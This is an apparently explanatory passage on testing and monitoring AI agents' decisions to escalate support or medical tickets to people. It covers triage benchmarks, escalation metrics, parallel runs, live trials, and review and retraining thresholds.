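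The emergency figure comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate test of four classic emergencies, such as stroke, the tool missed none in 128 responses. Combining the two tests would lower the miss rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates the miss rate for emergencies in general, because neither set of cases matches the mix that real users bring. A support desk can avoid this problem by weighting its test tickets to match the ones it receives.

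Small changes to a case can reveal unstable decisions. When a patient described suicidal thoughts, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses, but it appeared in none of the 16 responses when normal test results were added to the message. The researchers' comparison by race was inconclusive. The tool under-triaged Black patients in 17.0% of responses and white patients in 14.3%, but the true rate for Black patients could be anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients. A desk comparing customer groups may have to review extra tickets from the smaller ones.

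Others dispute the researchers' prompts, which made the tool choose one of four letters, rely only on the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, gave five other models an asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. Three models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of trials when they had to choose a letter, and in every trial when they could answer freely. The other two, both Claude models, recommended it every time in both formats. OpenAI also objected that people are meant to use the tool in a conversation with follow-up questions, according to the digital health publication DHInsights.

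The format can create false misses, but nobody has shown how many of the 33 it caused. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and removing the restrictions from the original prompts helped some models and hurt others. A support desk can avoid this dispute by testing the agent in its working setup and recording whether it transfers the customer, instead of asking it to choose from a list.

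### Benchmarks for asking and transferring

HiL-Bench, the set of programming tasks with missing details, has an unusually strong test of whether help was needed. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model could usually solve it when given every detail.

Scores on Trinh and colleagues' benchmark have risen quickly. On the public leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 solves 79.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 solves 77.3%, and GPT-6 Astra solves 65.3%. The top score is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's score in the original study when it had every detail from the start. Newer models are also better at programming, so not all of the improvement comes from asking better questions.

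The benchmark's other score, Ask-F1, combines the share of questions that were useful with the share of missing details that the agent found. It can rank agents differently than total cost does. Suppose a task has five missing details, each question costs 20 and each detail the agent doesn't find costs 200. An agent that asks two questions, both useful, scores 57% and has a total cost of 640. One that asks 20 questions and finds four details scores 32% but has a lower total cost, 600.

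Customer service benchmarks mostly judge transfers by what the agent is able or allowed to do. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) counts a transfer as necessary when the solution is outside the agent's control, such as unlocking a SIM card. A scoring guide for airline agents in *AutoMetrics* (2025) deducts marks when an agent handles requests that the policy reserves for people or transfers minor requests. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) instead uses a jury of language models to grade healthcare agents with six scoring guides that clinicians helped develop.

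### Turning a written policy into a check

A company can also test its own written policy automatically. The policy in *SCOPE* requires escalation when a customer raises the same unresolved problem at least three times, not counting messages that add something new. A small language model judges separately whether escalation was needed and whether it happened, and a short program compares the two answers.

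The test used 286 conversations, divided almost equally among needed escalations, missed ones, unneeded ones and conversations that the agent was right to keep. With three small models, the check was right in 82%, 89% and 95% of cases, compared with 56%, 66% and 69% when the same models were given the whole policy as one question. Another method, AFlow, did better than the check with the first two models, at 86% and 92%.

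About half of these conversations contained a mistake, but a working agent should make far fewer. If it mishandles 5% of conversations and the check is right 95% of the time on both good and bad ones, half of the conversations the check flags will be good ones, so people still need to read them.

The check also can't find faults in the policy. Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt a wrong answer that he had no reason to question, so under this rule the chatbot would have been right not to escalate.

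### Running the agent alongside the staff

In a parallel run, the agent records what it would do with each new ticket while the staff handle it as usual. This shows the company how the agent would handle current tickets without putting customers at risk. In a long conversation, the agent's decisions are a fair test only up to the point where it would have replied differently from the staff, because after that the customer is responding to a reply the agent would not have sent.

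Reviewers should look at a random sample of tickets where the agent and the staff agree, as well as those where they disagree. An agent that copied the staff's decisions exactly would never disagree with them, so reviewing only disagreements would reveal none of its mistakes. Tickets that neither would escalate are especially important, because some may have needed escalation without anyone noticing.

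A parallel run can't show how customers respond to the agent, so the next step is a small live trial. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes one in which 1,346 randomly chosen users got a new version of a conversational assistant and 1,328 got the old one. With the new version, replies that sent users to a person at their request fell from 5.6% to 3.1%, and replies that offered a person fell from 9.6% to 2.5%. But the rate at which users actually reached a person hardly changed, from 8.6% to 8.2%.

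The developers take the last result as evidence that the new version doesn't escalate too little. The result shows that transfers didn't fall much when offers did, but it doesn't show whether the users who needed a person were the ones who reached one.

### Why a steady escalation rate proves little

Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026) reports that escalations from AI agents to people held steady at 32% while the number of customer service chats that the AI agents handled grew 170-fold over five quarters. On its summary page, *Agentic Enterprise Index Second Edition*, Salesforce treats the steady rate as a sign of quality and concludes that agents can grow "without degrading the customer experience".

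Salesforce also reports that agents solved seven in ten chats without human help. This is probably the share of chats that were not escalated, which would be 68%. If so, chats in which the customer gave up or accepted a wrong answer count as solved. The data cover only businesses that used agents every month from February 2025 to April 2026, which leaves out any that dropped their agents because of poor results.

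The escalation rate can stay the same while costs rise sharply. Suppose the example desk escalates 1,500 tickets, or 15%, in each of two successive periods, and 1,000 tickets need escalation each time. If the desk escalates 600 of those 1,000 in the first period but only 300 in the second, misses rise from 400 to 700 and the cost rises from 110,000 to 170,000.

A falling escalation rate is also hard to interpret. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) examines a firm that paid people $7,806 a month to rate its agents' work. In September 2026, the firm received 428 fewer escalation tickets than expected from its earlier ratio of escalations to technical problems. Assuming a cost of $100 per escalation, the ratings paid for themselves if they caused at least 18% of that reduction, but it's impossible to tell from the data how much they caused.

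### When the log records the agent's own choices

After release, the agent's decisions begin to replace the staff's in the log. In the earlier example of reluctant clerks, who escalated only 40% of the tickets that needed a specialist, an agent with a cut-off of 0.5 would escalate nothing. A lower cut-off would have worked for a model trained on the old log, but the new log contains no escalations, so a model trained on it can't identify the tickets that need a specialist at any cut-off.

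Existing automation can have the same effect. Programs, not workers, started most of the handovers in the Alibaba chats that Wang and colleagues matched.

To prevent this, the company should keep the old staff log separate and record which person, rule or version of the agent made each new decision. It shouldn't treat an unreviewed ticket as correct just because the agent kept it. Specialists reviewing a random sample should answer each ticket before they see the agent's answer, so they don't simply approve it.

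### When to retrain and when to change the threshold

The same random reviews can show when the agent is getting worse. Suppose specialists review 170 kept tickets a month and normally find errors in eight or nine of them (5%). Chance alone would push that count to 15 or more in only about one month in 40, so 15 is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. If the true error rate doubled to 10%, the count would reach 15 in about three months out of four.

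If the product, the refund policy or the agent's underlying model changes, it makes sense to repeat the tests without waiting for errors. A change in specialists' workload affects the review cost, so it requires a new threshold but not retraining. If specialists judge fewer of the agent's escalations necessary while missed escalations rise, the agent has become worse at choosing which tickets to escalate and needs retraining.

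When reviewers find more errors, the company can use the agent's stated confidence on those tickets to help choose a fix. If the agent is right on only 80% of the tickets where it states 90% to 92% confidence, the company can set a stricter threshold to escalate those tickets immediately and recalibrate the estimates later. But if the agent is 98% confident in its wrong answers about a new discount, a threshold strict enough to catch them would also send many easy tickets to specialists. The company should instead escalate every question about that discount until it has retrained the agent.
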